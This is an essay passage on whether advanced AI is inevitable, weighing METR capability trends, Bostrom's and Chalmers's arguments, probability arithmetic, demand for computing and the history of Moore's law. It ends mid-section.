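# Does Progress in Computing Make Advanced AI Inevitable?

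## What exactly is said to be inevitable?

The inevitability thesis about artificial intelligence (AI) is the claim that someone will build advanced AI whatever particular people, companies or governments choose. Advanced AI means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, including systems more capable than those in use in December 2026. Supporters usually argue that because computing keeps getting cheaper and demand for it keeps growing, someone will eventually have both the means and a reason to build such a system. Opponents reply that institutions, markets and laws affect which technologies people build, when, and in what form. The dispute has practical consequences because a government that accepts the thesis has reason to prepare for advanced AI and little reason to try to stop it.

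Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behavior depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. Developers train such a system by running it on large amounts of text, images or practice problems while a procedure repeatedly adjusts the numbers to improve the output. The trained system is called a model. An agent is a model that can use tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to work through a job in many steps. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system, and engineers usually count it in arithmetic operations.

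The thesis differs from technological determinism, with which it is often confused. Technological determinism is the view that technology develops largely by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. Someone can think advanced AI is unavoidable for entirely social reasons, as the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge did in 1993 when he argued that competition would defeat any ban. Someone can also believe that technology strongly influences history without believing that history had to go as it did. In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom treats technological capability as a key influence on the ground rules of civilization, but allows that if history were re-run, the Industrial Revolution might have happened at another time and place, or never.

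### What AI could do by late 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks progress by estimating an agent's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the agent has a 50% chance of completing. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes METR's method. METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks it averages the times of the successful attempts. It then runs the agent six times on each task, fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human completion time, and finds the time at which that chance is 50%. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, so an agent with a two-hour horizon does not necessarily work for two hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

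Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and their METR coworkers introduced the measure in March 2025, when the best models had a horizon of around 50 minutes. That figure had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that rate the horizon grows about tenfold in a year, compared with a little more than threefold at the earlier rate.

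The doubling time of AI time horizons is better established than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times, including those for tasks that no human tester finished. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual spread between people, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be off if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

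None of these numbers measures "most intellectual work". METR warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can automate all jobs, because most jobs involve other people and lack a success test that a computer can score. The November update included some work of this kind. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, METR rated newer models "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, while models from a year earlier had been clearly below it.

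The research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own daily work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, although two reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. Epoch's staff are a demanding comparison, and a model could fall short of them while outdoing many other people. Still, on this evidence advanced AI had not arrived by late 2026, and whether it must arrive was still a question about the future.

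### Four claims in one word

People who call advanced AI inevitable may mean any of these:

- It will arrive some day.
- It will arrive by about a certain date.
- It will take a certain form, for instance autonomous systems that replace workers as opposed to tools that assist them.
- No one can prevent it.

Writers often make several claims of inevitability together. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that full automation will come and that no effort can prevent it, though they grant that people can delay it. But evidence for one of these claims need not support another, and treating them as the same causes much confusion.

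*The Singularity* (2010), by the philosopher David Chalmers, lists some well-known forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would exist by 2000, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 1996 that runaway machine intelligence would come by 2021. Neither forecast came true. The inventor Ray Kurzweil's date for human-level AI, 2030, has not yet passed. A missed date is some evidence that the problem is harder than the forecaster thought, but arrival in a later decade remains quite possible. Bostrom compares this to a journey in which nobody may be able to say where the traveler will be after one hour, though it is predictable that she will have reached her destination after five.

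Forecasters also underestimate progress, or think they have. In January 2026 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with 15 and 40 hours as the 20th and 80th percentiles. By early March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for a new model, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecasts already seemed much too conservative. The November figure of up to 27 hours was close to the original forecast, although METR had changed its tasks by then, so the two numbers are not strictly comparable. A specialist thus had trouble forecasting a single measure less than a year ahead, which is a reason to be cautious about dates but has almost no bearing on whether advanced AI will ever exist.

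The form that advanced AI would take is a separate question. Chalmers described several routes to human-level AI: simulating a brain neuron by neuron, evolving a population of programs through variation and selection, writing the program directly, or building a system that learns from its surroundings. He doubted that direct programming would succeed but didn't rule out the others. These routes would produce very different machines. Even if we were convinced that one of them will work some day, we would still know little about which one, and even less about who will own the result or what people will use it for.

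The strongest of the four claims is that no one can prevent advanced AI. A prediction that advanced AI will arrive does not establish this claim. We can be nearly certain that a neighbor will eat breakfast tomorrow and still think the neighbor could skip it. Similarly, advanced AI might arrive because nobody who could stop it chose to do so. The claim is also ambiguous, because "no one" could mean no single actor or not even all actors together. A single voter usually can't change the result of a national election, even though voters together decide it. Evidence that one company or country could not stop AI by abstaining is not evidence that all of them acting together could not.

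METR's trend supports claims about dates if developers keep working as they have since 2019. It includes no period in which the major developers stopped, so it cannot show what would happen if they did.

### Bostrom's completion conjecture

Careful writers have attached conditions to the claim that advanced AI will arrive. Bostrom's technological completion conjecture is about technology in general. It holds that if scientific and technological development efforts do not "effectively cease", humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. "Possible" here means consistent with physical law and material constraints.

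The idea behind it is that the short-run path of research does not determine which capabilities people eventually have. Funding can speed up one capability and delay another. But if science keeps advancing in many fields, the neglected capability will become achievable anyway, perhaps by an indirect route, or because better instruments and understanding have made the direct route very easy. On this view, a patron who refuses to pay for a telescope delays astronomy, but once opticians make good lenses for spectacles, somebody will use two of them to build a telescope.

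Bostrom stresses that the conjecture could be false, and describes two ways this could happen. A capability might be physically possible but so difficult that even an indefinitely long effort would never reach it. Or people might never develop the only technology that would provide a capability, even though they could and even though science and technology continue in other fields. Someone might also accept the conjecture but expect its condition to fail, because they think development as a whole will stop before the work is complete.

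The most important possibility for AI policy is that people could develop a technology but never do. A permanent and effective ban on advanced AI, in a world that otherwise went on doing science, would be an example. The conjecture amounts to a bet that this will not happen, on the grounds that general progress keeps lowering the effort required and so makes it steadily harder to keep abstaining. This argument has force, particularly where a small group could do the work cheaply and unseen, but it is not a proof, and Bostrom does not offer it as one. He remarks that one may find the underlying idea plausible while doubting that the conjecture is strictly true, and then look for the exceptions.

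Even where the conjecture holds, it does not determine when a capability will arrive or which machines will provide it. As Bostrom notes, obtaining a capability does not imply that people will use it in a particular way, or at all. The order in which technologies arrive, the laws around them and chance would still affect the outcome.

### Chalmers's premise and its defeaters

Chalmers wrote about AI specifically. He was analyzing an argument that ends in superintelligence, meaning AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument starts from the premise that there will be AI "before long, absent defeaters". By AI he means a system at least as intelligent as an average human, which is close to advanced AI as defined above. "Before long" means within centuries, a period he chose to make the premise conservative. He thought the probability of human-level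 AI before 2100 was somewhere over one-half, and he would have been surprised to see it within three decades.

Chalmers gives two main arguments. The emulation argument is that the brain is a machine, that people will in time be able to simulate it closely, and that a close enough simulation would behave intelligently. The evolutionary argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have some foresight, should be able to produce it faster. Carl Shulman and Bostrom raised a difficulty for the second argument. Intelligent life might be an extraordinary fluke, and any creature able to think about the question would still find itself on a planet where the fluke had occurred. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers responded to this and other criticisms by making the evolutionary argument secondary to the emulation argument.

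Neither argument relies on the growth of computing power as such. In 2010, Chalmers thought software was the biggest bottleneck, since no one had come close to finding the right algorithms. He also thought hardware trends were a poor guide to when AI would arrive. A person can therefore accept his premise and still reject the idea that faster chips will produce AI more or less by themselves.

He calls anything that stops people from using their capacity to build AI a "defeater", and he names three kinds. The first is disaster, such as a nuclear war, which might set back technology enormously. The second is disinclination, where people could build AI but do not care to. The third is active prevention, where people conclude that the results would be bad and stop the research that would lead to them.

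Chalmers does not think that considerations internal to artificial intelligence can rule out any of these. Facts about algorithms, brains and chips bear on what builders would be able to do, but whether a war breaks out, or whether governments agree on a prohibition and enforce it, depends on politics and much else. He adds that one can argue about how likely such events are, but on other grounds. When the philosopher Jesse Prinz objected that humanity might well destroy itself first, through disease, environmental damage or weapons, Chalmers replied that perhaps it would, and that he was happy enough with the limited conclusion.

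Chalmers limits "defeaters" to things that stop people from using a capacity they have or would gain. If the term covered every possible cause of failure, the premise that there will be AI "absent defeaters" would mean only that there will be AI unless there isn't. If people tried hard for many centuries, in good conditions, and failed because the problem was too difficult, that difficulty would not count as a defeater, and the premise would be false. The distinction is sometimes unclear, since a shortage of resources might count as an obstacle to using a capacity or as a sign that the capacity never existed.

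Bostrom's conjecture and Chalmers's premise sound alike, but different events would refute them. The comparison assumes that human-level machine intelligence is an important basic capability in Bostrom's sense.

| What happens | Bostrom's conjecture | Chalmers's premise |
|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe ends scientific work for good | Survives, since its condition fails | Survives, since a disaster is a defeater |
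| A lasting ban stops advanced AI while other science continues | Fails | Survives, since active prevention is a defeater |
| Advanced AI is possible but too hard for any length of effort | Fails | Fails |
| Advanced AI is physically impossible | Survives, since it covers only possible technologies | Fails |
| Advanced AI takes ten thousand years of steady work | Survives, since it has no date | Fails |

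They differ most in the row on a lasting ban. Chalmers's premise is compatible with a successful decision not to build advanced AI, so citing it to show that such a decision is hopeless misreads it. Bostrom's conjecture does rule out a permanent ban, but only by assumption, so evidence that such a ban would fail has to come from elsewhere.

### The arithmetic of "eventually"

People often argue informally that advanced AI will arrive because each year there is some chance that someone builds it, and given enough years even a small chance becomes a certainty. This argument is sometimes right, and a short calculation shows when.

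Let h_t be the chance that someone builds advanced AI in year t, given that nobody has built it before. The chance of getting through year t without it is then 1 − h_t, and the chance that nobody ever builds it is the product of these terms over all years:

(1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × (1 − h₃) × …

If advanced AI has a constant 2% chance of arriving each year, the chance of a century without it is 0.98 to the power of 100, or about 13%. That leaves about an 87% chance that it arrives within the century, and over longer periods the chance rises toward 100%. If the yearly chance instead starts at 2% but shrinks by 5% of its value each year, to 1.9%, then about 1.8%, and so on, the chance that advanced AI ever arrives is only about 33%. Nearly all of that chance accumulates in the first hundred years.

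| Yearly chance (invented for illustration) | Built within 50 years | Built within 100 years | Ever built |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 2% | 64% | 87% | 100% |
| Constant 0.5% | 22% | 39% | 100% |
| Starts at 2%, shrinks by 5% a year | 31% | 33% | 33% |
| Starts at 10%, shrinks by 5% a year | 85% | 87% | 87% |

Unless a single year brings certainty, eventual arrival is certain only if the yearly chances add up to an unlimited total. A constant 2% chance each year meets this condition, but the shrinking series adds up to just 0.4, however long it runs. Arrival is therefore inevitable in the long run only if the yearly chance doesn't shrink too quickly.

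Bostrom's reasoning about neglected technologies amounts to a claim that the yearly chance of advanced AI will not fade, because general progress makes every later attempt easier. Chalmers's defeaters are ways the chance could fade. A war that set research back by fifty years would lower it only temporarily, which would delay advanced AI. To prevent advanced AI permanently, a disaster, a loss of interest or a ban would have to keep pushing the yearly chance lower, or reduce it to zero and keep it there. A policy that cut the yearly chance from 2% to a steady 0.5% would not prevent advanced AI in the long run, but many people would call it a success because it would move the point at which arrival becomes more likely than not from about 35 years away to about 139 (see the 0.5% row).

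Uncertainty about whether advanced AI is feasible has a similar effect. Someone who thinks there is a one in ten chance that it is permanently beyond human reach cannot consistently put the chance of its eventual arrival above 90%, however hard people try. Each year of failure should also lower this person's estimate for the next year, because failure is some evidence that advanced AI is out of reach.

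Advanced AI could also be certain to arrive eventually and still be unlikely to arrive within a million years. If the yearly chance of arrival were 2% in the first year, half of that 2% in the second, a third of it in the third and so on, the sum of the yearly chances would grow without limit, and arrival would be mathematically certain. But the chance that nobody had built advanced AI after a million years would still be about 75%.

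The opposite case is probably closer to what supporters of the thesis have in mind in 2026. If the yearly chance of arrival is already 10%, it can shrink by 5% a year from now on and arrival is still about 87% likely, with nearly all of that probability falling in the first fifty years. Anyone who puts the present chance that high hardly needs an argument about the long run. Their case depends on whether the forces now driving AI will keep operating over the next few decades, and whether anyone could weaken them in that time.

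## Why would demand for information processing lead to advanced AI?

Some supporters of the inevitability thesis expect demand for information processing to keep AI advancing. Their reasoning runs through four premises:

1. A complex economy needs ever more information processed and communicated.
2. The money people spend on meeting that need pays for better and cheaper computers.
3. Cheap computing makes AI methods workable that used to be too slow or expensive.
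4. Workable AI is profitable, so companies build it.

If the premises are right, people can bring about advanced AI without wanting it. Shippers tracking freight, banks clearing checks and teenagers buying game consoles all help pay for it without meaning to, and it would be hard to persuade all of them to stop. But premise 4 concerns AI that works well enough to sell, which could fall far short of advanced AI, so the argument needs a further step.

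### Steam, railroads and punch cards

James Beniger made a detailed historical case for the first premise in *The Control Revolution* (1986). He defines control as influencing something toward a goal chosen in advance. Control requires information processing to compare the present state with the goal, and communication to send instructions and receive results. For centuries merchants managed this with letters and trusted relatives. Then steam power sped up the making and moving of goods until people could no longer keep track of them, which Beniger calls a crisis of control.

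The railroads faced the problem first. In the early 1840s most of them ran trains at up to thirty miles an hour on a single track, so head-on collisions were a constant danger. Some lines sent all their trains one way one day and the other way the next. On busier lines, the first of two approaching trains waited at a siding until the other had passed. After several accidents, one line, the Western, gave its conductors synchronized watches, precise timetables and standard instructions for delays and breakdowns. The telegraph, which Samuel Morse demonstrated in 1844, also helped, and by the 1850s the railroads' main difficulty was keeping track of their cars and staff. JoAnne Yates also says that railroads developed formal internal communication before factories did. According to AcaWiki's summary of her book, *Control Through Communication*, railroads had to avoid collisions and send regular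 reports to their many owners.

In Beniger's account, the crisis spread to the distribution of goods in the 1850s, to factories in the late 1860s and to marketing in the early 1880s. Companies responded with bureaucracies, standard forms, typewriters and telephones. Governments had similar troubles. In 1889 American officials feared that they would not finish tabulating the 1890 census before the 1900 census began. A committee compared two methods of sorting slips or cards by hand with Herman Hollerith's machine, which counted people electrically from holes punched in cards. The machine was used to tabulate the 1890 census, insurers and railroads soon adopted it, and Hollerith's business grew into IBM. Beniger treats the computer as a late development in this history and thinks the United States had essentially become an information society by the late 1930s.

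His account also explains why the need might keep growing. Faster production requires better control, which in turn allows still faster production. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in a review of *The Control Revolution*, admired the book but pointed out that it covers little about the military and almost nothing outside the United States, and doesn't discuss computerization in detail. The first premise is still fairly secure, at least for industrial economies, but these gaps limit how much the book can support the others.

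Beniger writes that harnessing steam and other inanimate energy "led inevitably to an increased need for control", but a need can go unmet. A railroad without telegraphs or timetables would have had to run fewer trains or accept more crashes.

### How fast capacity has grown

The best-known attempt to measure the growth of information processing covers 60 technologies, including paper, vinyl records and hard disks, between 1986 and 2007. *How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute* (Hilbert and López, 2012) explains the method. The study measures storage and communication by the number of bits that would remain after the best compression available in 2007. A disk full of uncompressed video from 1986 counts for only a sixtieth of its nominal size, because 2007 software could compress the video that much. For computing, the study counts the instructions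 per second that the world's machines could carry out.

| Capacity, 1986–2007 | Growth per year | Doubling time | Total growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose computing | 58% | 1.5 years | about 15,000-fold |
| Two-way telecommunication | 28% | 2.8 years | about 180-fold |
| Storage | 23% | 3.3 years | about 77-fold |
| Broadcasting | 6% | 12 years | about 3-fold |

Broadcasting grew at about the same pace as the world economy, while computing grew about nine times as fast. These figures measure what machines could do, so an idle computer counts as much as a busy one. They also reflect falling prices. People may have bought so much computing because it became cheap, and the economy might have functioned with less.

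The series ends in 2007 because that was the last year for which Hilbert and López could get reliable global statistics. More recent figures are too narrow to extend it. Many count tokens, the words and fragments of words that language models read and write. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to AI models, handled more than 100 trillion tokens in 2025. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) found that the average request from a coding agent grew from 41,000 tokens in March 2026 to 118,000 in October. The Atlanta Fed (2026), part of the US central bank, reported that American firms spent $1,358 per employee on AI in 2025 and expected to spend $2,068 in 2026. Demand for AI is clearly growing quickly, but none of these figures gives a world total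 for information processing.

### Who pays for better computers

*The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2018) describes the cycle behind premise 2. The first computers were so expensive that only a few users, such as the military, could justify buying them. Their purchases financed better and cheaper chips. Those chips attracted new kinds of buyers, whose purchases financed the next improvement. Most buyers could use the same chip, which helped the cycle along. In 1969 the Japanese company Busicom asked Intel to make chips for a calculator, and Intel designed a processor that could be programmed for other jobs too. By one estimate, processors became about 400,000 times faster over the following decades.

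The cycle works only if buyers purchase enough additional computing when prices fall. If they bought the same amount for less money, chip makers would have less revenue to put into better chips. Economists measure buyers' response to price by the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by 1%. If the elasticity is ε at every price, cutting the price to a fraction p of its old level multiplies the quantity bought by p^(−ε) and total spending by p^(1−ε).

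Suppose the elasticity is 1.5 and the price halves. A firm that used to buy 100 hours of computing at $1 an hour would now buy 2^1.5 times as much, or about 283 hours, at 50 cents an hour, and its bill would rise from $100 to about $141. Spending rises whenever the elasticity is above one. If it is below one, people use more computing but spend less on it.

Most actual estimates are below 1.5. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (Hull and Sattath, 2026), a paper on cryptocurrency mining, collects several estimates for cloud computing, in which customers rent computers over the internet.

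| Estimate | Elasticity | Use after price halves | Spending after price halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 1.5 | 2.8 times | 1.41 times |
| Amazon's cloud, 2013 | 1.2 | 2.3 times | 1.15 times |
| Recent cloud study, highest group average | 0.94 | 1.9 times | 0.96 times |
| Recent cloud study, lowest group average | 0.63 | 1.5 times | 0.77 times |
| Another recent cloud study | 0.5 | 1.4 times | 0.71 times |

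Demirer and colleagues estimated the short-run elasticity of demand for AI models at just above one by looking at how sales responded to day-to-day price differences between companies selling access to the same model. Some of that response must come from customers changing sellers, so a price cut probably has a weaker effect on total use. *State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter, describes demand as inelastic overall, though some models became so cheap that people used them for far more tasks and consumed more tokens in total. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) predicts, reasonably but without measurements, that demand for AI will be elastic because lower prices make new applications worthwhile.

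Short-run estimates probably understate the long-run response, which matters most here. They measure how existing customers react soon after a price change, but exclude demand from a company founded five years later because computing has become cheap. A rough calculation suggests how large the long-run response might be. Ilkka Tuomi's *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* cites an estimate that desktop computer prices, adjusted for quality, fell by about 25% a year from 1979 to 1999. If falling prices alone had caused computing capacity to grow by 58% a year, the elasticity would have been about 1.6. But the price and capacity figures cover periods that only partly overlap, other price estimates differ widely, and the calculation attributes all the growth to falling prices, when some of it came from higher incomes and from inventions such as the web.

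Tuomi's more basic objection is that premise 2 has the order of events wrong. Many people take Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years, as a sign of society's demand for computing. Tuomi thinks chip makers improved their chips faster than customers needed and then had to find or create markets for them. In the early 1960s Robert Noyce of Fairchild offered chips at far below their manufacturing cost because he expected the cost to fall soon. By Tuomi's account the industry then outgrew its markets several times, and calculators, the IBM PC and the internet in turn created new demand. New software also used up much of the added speed, so customers had to buy faster machines to run it.

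If Tuomi is right, the growth of computing depended on investors and managers who were willing to risk money on customers they didn't yet have, so it looks less like the automatic result of a need. But the cycle still continued, because most of these investments paid off and the profits financed new ones.

Strong demand doesn't guarantee rapid improvement either. Around 1917 the Hamilton-Beach company sold a home motor for $11.50 that could drive a sewing machine and various other appliances. Thompson and Spanuth note that sales of such a motor might have financed steady improvement, as sales of processors later did. But motors didn't become cheap and powerful fast enough, and manufacturers switched to a different motor for each appliance. People wanted a lot of motor power and got it without anything like Moore's law. The physics of chips allowed much faster progress, which the demand argument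 assumes.

### Chips made for games

Tine Kolenik (2021), in *Information Society, Electronics and AI*, states a strong form of premise 3, that the growth of chip capabilities has "basically guaranteed" that AI will solve harder problems in time. The history of neural networks gives this view some support. Sara Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, points out that most of the methods behind modern networks are old. Researchers invented backpropagation, the standard method for working out how to adjust a network's numbers, in 1963 and reinvented it twice by 1988. Networks designed for images date from the 1980s, but the field as a whole took them seriously only about three decades later. When Chalmers called software the biggest bottleneck in 2010, much of the software that soon succeeded had already been published. Researchers had lacked machines fast enough to show what it could do.

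The computers of the time were poorly suited to training neural networks. Most of the computation in a neural network is multiplying large grids of numbers, which can be split into many small calculations done at the same time. A computer's ordinary processor, or CPU, is good at following long and varied lists of instructions, but it can move only a limited amount of data to and from memory at once. A graphics processing unit, or GPU, draws moving scenes by doing the same simple calculation on many numbers at once. In the 2000s, researchers began to train networks on GPUs that manufacturers had designed for video games. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), a survey by Jürgen Schmidhuber, reports that this could make training 50 or more times faster. In 2012, a Google team used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that recognized cats. A year later, another team did the same task with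 two CPU cores and four GPUs.

This story supports two different conclusions. The first is that general demand for computing produced what AI needed. Schmidhuber credits the huge, competitive market for games with driving down the price of GPUs, and film studios also wanted fast graphics. With so many kinds of demand, there was a good chance that somebody would pay for a chip that suited neural networks, even if they knew nothing about neural networks.

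Hooker thinks the outcome depended much more on luck. She says a research idea wins the "hardware lottery" when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. She calls the arrival of GPUs a "hardware fluke". Several teams had designed chips for neural networks in the 1980s and 1990s, but there was no consumer market to cover the cost. The maker of one highly parallel computer, the Connection Machine, went bankrupt after its military research funding ran out.

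For a long time, demand for ordinary computing held back neural networks. CPUs were improving so quickly that a specialized chip, which took years and millions of dollars to develop, would soon have fallen behind newer CPUs. Thompson and Spanuth found that this changed only when CPU progress slowed. CPU performance per dollar improved by 48% a year from 2000 to 2004, but by less than 10% a year after 2008. So the kind of computing people pay for matters, and premise 3 is too simple if it treats all cheap computing as equally useful for AI.

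Without games, the breakthrough in neural networks would probably have come later and cost more, but it's difficult to see why it would never have come. Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know how an idea would have fared on different hardware. The slowdown in CPUs would have made specialized chips more attractive anyway, but chip companies prefer to design for methods that already make money, and neural networks had not yet proved themselves. They might have remained stuck, unable to attract specialized chips without the successes that those chips would make possible. The Google experiment suggests a way out, since a rich company could get impressive results by using thousands of ordinary processors.

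Luck may have had a more lasting effect on the kind of AI that people built. Most current language models use a design called the Transformer, which relies on the large, regular calculations that GPUs do well. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) argues that this fit attracted money, tools and further research until the design's dominance seemed theoretically inevitable, even though it was partly due to convenience. Hooker cites capsule networks, an alternative design for recognizing images that runs reasonably well on CPUs but very poorly on GPUs. Few researchers will pursue a design that runs badly on their machines, so its merits may remain unknown.

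### Why more processing need not mean intelligence

The weakest step in the argument is the one after the first three premises, from demand for information processing to advanced AI. Even if an economy needs ever more information processing and computers keep getting cheaper, people can meet most of the need with databases, communication networks and narrow software, meaning programs that each do one kind of task. For example, a bank that has to process ten times as many payments needs a bigger payment system, but that system doesn't have to be able to write a legal brief as well.

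Beniger's own examples illustrate the difficulty. The Western's conductors prevented collisions by following a timetable. Beniger writes that the railroad used them "not for their strength or agility, nor for their knowledge or intelligence", but for their ability to store and process information. Computers could have taken over many of their functions. During the Second World War, two special-purpose calculators designed by Konrad Zuse replaced thirty women who did calculations for a German aircraft company. The calculators did this work without general intelligence, which the company did not need.

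Organizations can also reduce the amount of information they have to process. Beniger, following the sociologist Max Weber, calls this rationalization and defines it as destroying or ignoring information to make it easier to process. Fixed prices save a shop from bargaining with each customer. Standard grades of wheat let a trader buy a carload without inspecting it. Such measures helped industrial economies grow without a matching increase in intelligence.

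Supporters of the argument sometimes simply assert the missing step. *Intelligent Computing* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2022), for example, states that traditional data processing is "far from being able to meet" people's growing desire for intelligence. That may be true, but it needs evidence beyond the growth in data and computing.

### Judgment as the bottleneck

Demand for information processing could lead to advanced AI because human judgment becomes the bottleneck once everything else is cheap. Suppose an insurance company spends $100 on each claim, of which $90 goes on handling records and $10 on an adjuster who decides what is fair. Software then makes the record handling a hundred times cheaper. The cost of a claim drops to $10.90, and the adjuster's share rises from 10% to about 92%. Even free record handling would save only another 90 cents, so to cut costs further the company has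 to spend less on judgment. The same would be true of many other businesses, and as ordinary computing improved, they would pay more for a machine that could replace human judgment. Kolenik describes a related problem, information overload, in which computers produce more material than people can take in.

According to this reply, the success of narrow software is a reason to want something better. That fits Beniger's history, in which solving one problem of control tended to expose another. But a strong incentive doesn't make something possible, as the long search for a cure for the common cold shows. Organizations can also reduce their need for judgment without building a machine that has it. Around 1903, for example, the insurer New York Life began assigning numerical values to the factors that made a person a good or bad risk, so clerks could add up points where someone would previously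 have had to weigh the whole case.

Mistakes add to the cost of using AI. *The Headless Firm* (2026) counts the cost of giving an AI agent a task as compute plus the expected cost of errors. If a task takes 10 cents of compute and carries a 1% chance of a $500 mistake, the total is $5.10. Making compute ten times cheaper saves only 9 cents, while halving the chance of a mistake saves $2.50. Cheaper compute therefore makes buyers care more about reliability, which is a reason to pay for more capable models. But a buyer might instead have a person check the work, or give the agent only tasks where mistakes cost little.

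Customers' purchases so far partly support the reply. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of a given level of capability had fallen about a thousandfold since 2023, while the average price paid per token stayed roughly constant because buyers moved to better models. The newsletter post *LLMs werden radikal billiger* quotes a later version of the study, in which the token-weighted median capability score of the models in use rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025. If customers had wanted only cheap text processing, they could have kept the older models and paid almost nothing.

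On the other hand, most use was of models below the frontier. Programmers chose models close to the best available, but people who wanted translation or role-play mostly chose considerably weaker ones. For many purposes, the best models didn't seem to be worth their higher price. Some demand for more capable models may therefore end well before advanced AI is developed, although a few valuable uses, such as programming, could pay for a lot of development by themselves.

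Sellers have a stronger incentive than buyers to favor one general system over thousands of narrow ones. An insurer doesn't need claims software that can also design bridges, but a seller can spread the cost of developing one model over customers in every industry. Intel was in a similar position when Busicom wanted a calculator. A programmable processor suited no customer perfectly, but Intel could sell it to all of them, and they would pay for the software to adapt it. Even the weaker models on OpenRouter are mostly general language models, which suggests that the same economics already applies to AI.

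The example of home motors is a reason not to take this argument too far. General-purpose products keep their market as long as they improve too fast for specialized ones to stay ahead, and chips became more specialized when general-purpose processors began improving more slowly. If general AI models keep improving at close to the pace METR has measured, developers will have good commercial reasons to make them even more general. If progress slows, cheap models tailored to particular jobs could take much of the market, leaving less revenue to pay for making models more general.

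## Does computing improve whatever people decide?

The argument from demand relies on computing getting steadily cheaper. Moore's law held for decades, through recessions and changes of government, but chip makers put a lot of deliberate work into keeping it going, and their decisions sometimes changed the pace. Even so, people often talk about the falling price of computing as if it were a natural process.

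### How a forecast became a schedule

Gordon Moore made his forecast in 1965, while working at Fairchild. In *Establishing Moore's Law*, Mollick (2006) explains that his reasoning was economic. Processing a silicon wafer costs about the same however many components engineers fit on it, so fitting more lowers the cost of each. But a random defect is more likely to ruin a larger chip. So at any given time, the cost per component is lowest at a particular number of components per chip. Moore plotted that number from five data points, saw that it was doubling every year, and predicted 65,000 components per chip by 1975.

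That prediction came true, but the law then changed. In 1975 Moore forecast that the doubling time would lengthen to about two years by 1980. He expected a new memory chip, the charge-coupled device, to use space so efficiently that clever layout could bring no further gains. The device failed because it was sensitive to natural background radiation, and the slowdown came almost immediately. The popular press later settled on a doubling time of 18 months, while Mollick's measurements of memory chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s gave about 26 months. He concludes that Moore's law was a series of different laws, which looked like one accurate law because people revised it as the industry changed.

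Moore told Mollick that he didn't think anybody in 1975 was planning their business around the law. Competition from Japan soon made the pace hard to ignore. Between 1976 and 1979 the Japanese government and five electronics companies ran a joint research program, and the government paid $250 million, 40% of the cost. The next important product was a 64-kilobit memory chip. Most American firms tried experimental techniques that would also prepare them for the following generation, and ran into delays. The Japanese firms improved their existing designs and reached the market almost two years earlier. By 1983 they had three-quarters of the world market for this type of memory.

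Mollick thinks without the Japanese firms, the American delays would simply have pushed back the whole generation of chips. Once several countries were competing, a firm that fell behind had to sell into a market where its rivals had already cut their costs and prices. The American firms had found that trying to get ahead was risky too.

The chip industry later wrote the schedule of Moore's law into roadmaps. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (Lécuyer, 2020) reports that Intel could keep to the law only if other companies developed the necessary materials and machines, so Moore and his closest associates promoted it throughout the industry. They also established national and then international roadmaps, which set out what chips would need in future years. *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?*, by the historian Cyrus Mody in IEEE Spectrum, explains why this was useful. Making a chip takes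 many interdependent steps, and different firms supply the tools for each. These firms have to plan a change long before the chips that need it exist, and a common target lets them do so without knowing exactly what everyone else is doing.

By 2013 well over 1,000 scientists and engineers worked on the international roadmap, which looked 15 years ahead. Kahng's *The ITRS Design Technology and System Drivers Roadmap* describes how they colored a requirement red if nobody knew how to meet it. These "red bricks" helped the industry decide where to spend its research money.

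### Was it self-fulfilling?

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, in *Knowing Machines*, argues that patterns of technological change persist partly because engineers and investors believe they will. His best example is supercomputers. From the mid-1960s to the early 1980s, designers broadly agreed on how fast the machines would improve, for example tenfold every five years. The designer of the ETA10 told MacKenzie that he had decided the machine must be ten times as fast as its predecessor. An expert told him that the basic chips would be about four times as fast, so he planned to get the remaining factor of 2.5 by using several processors at once.

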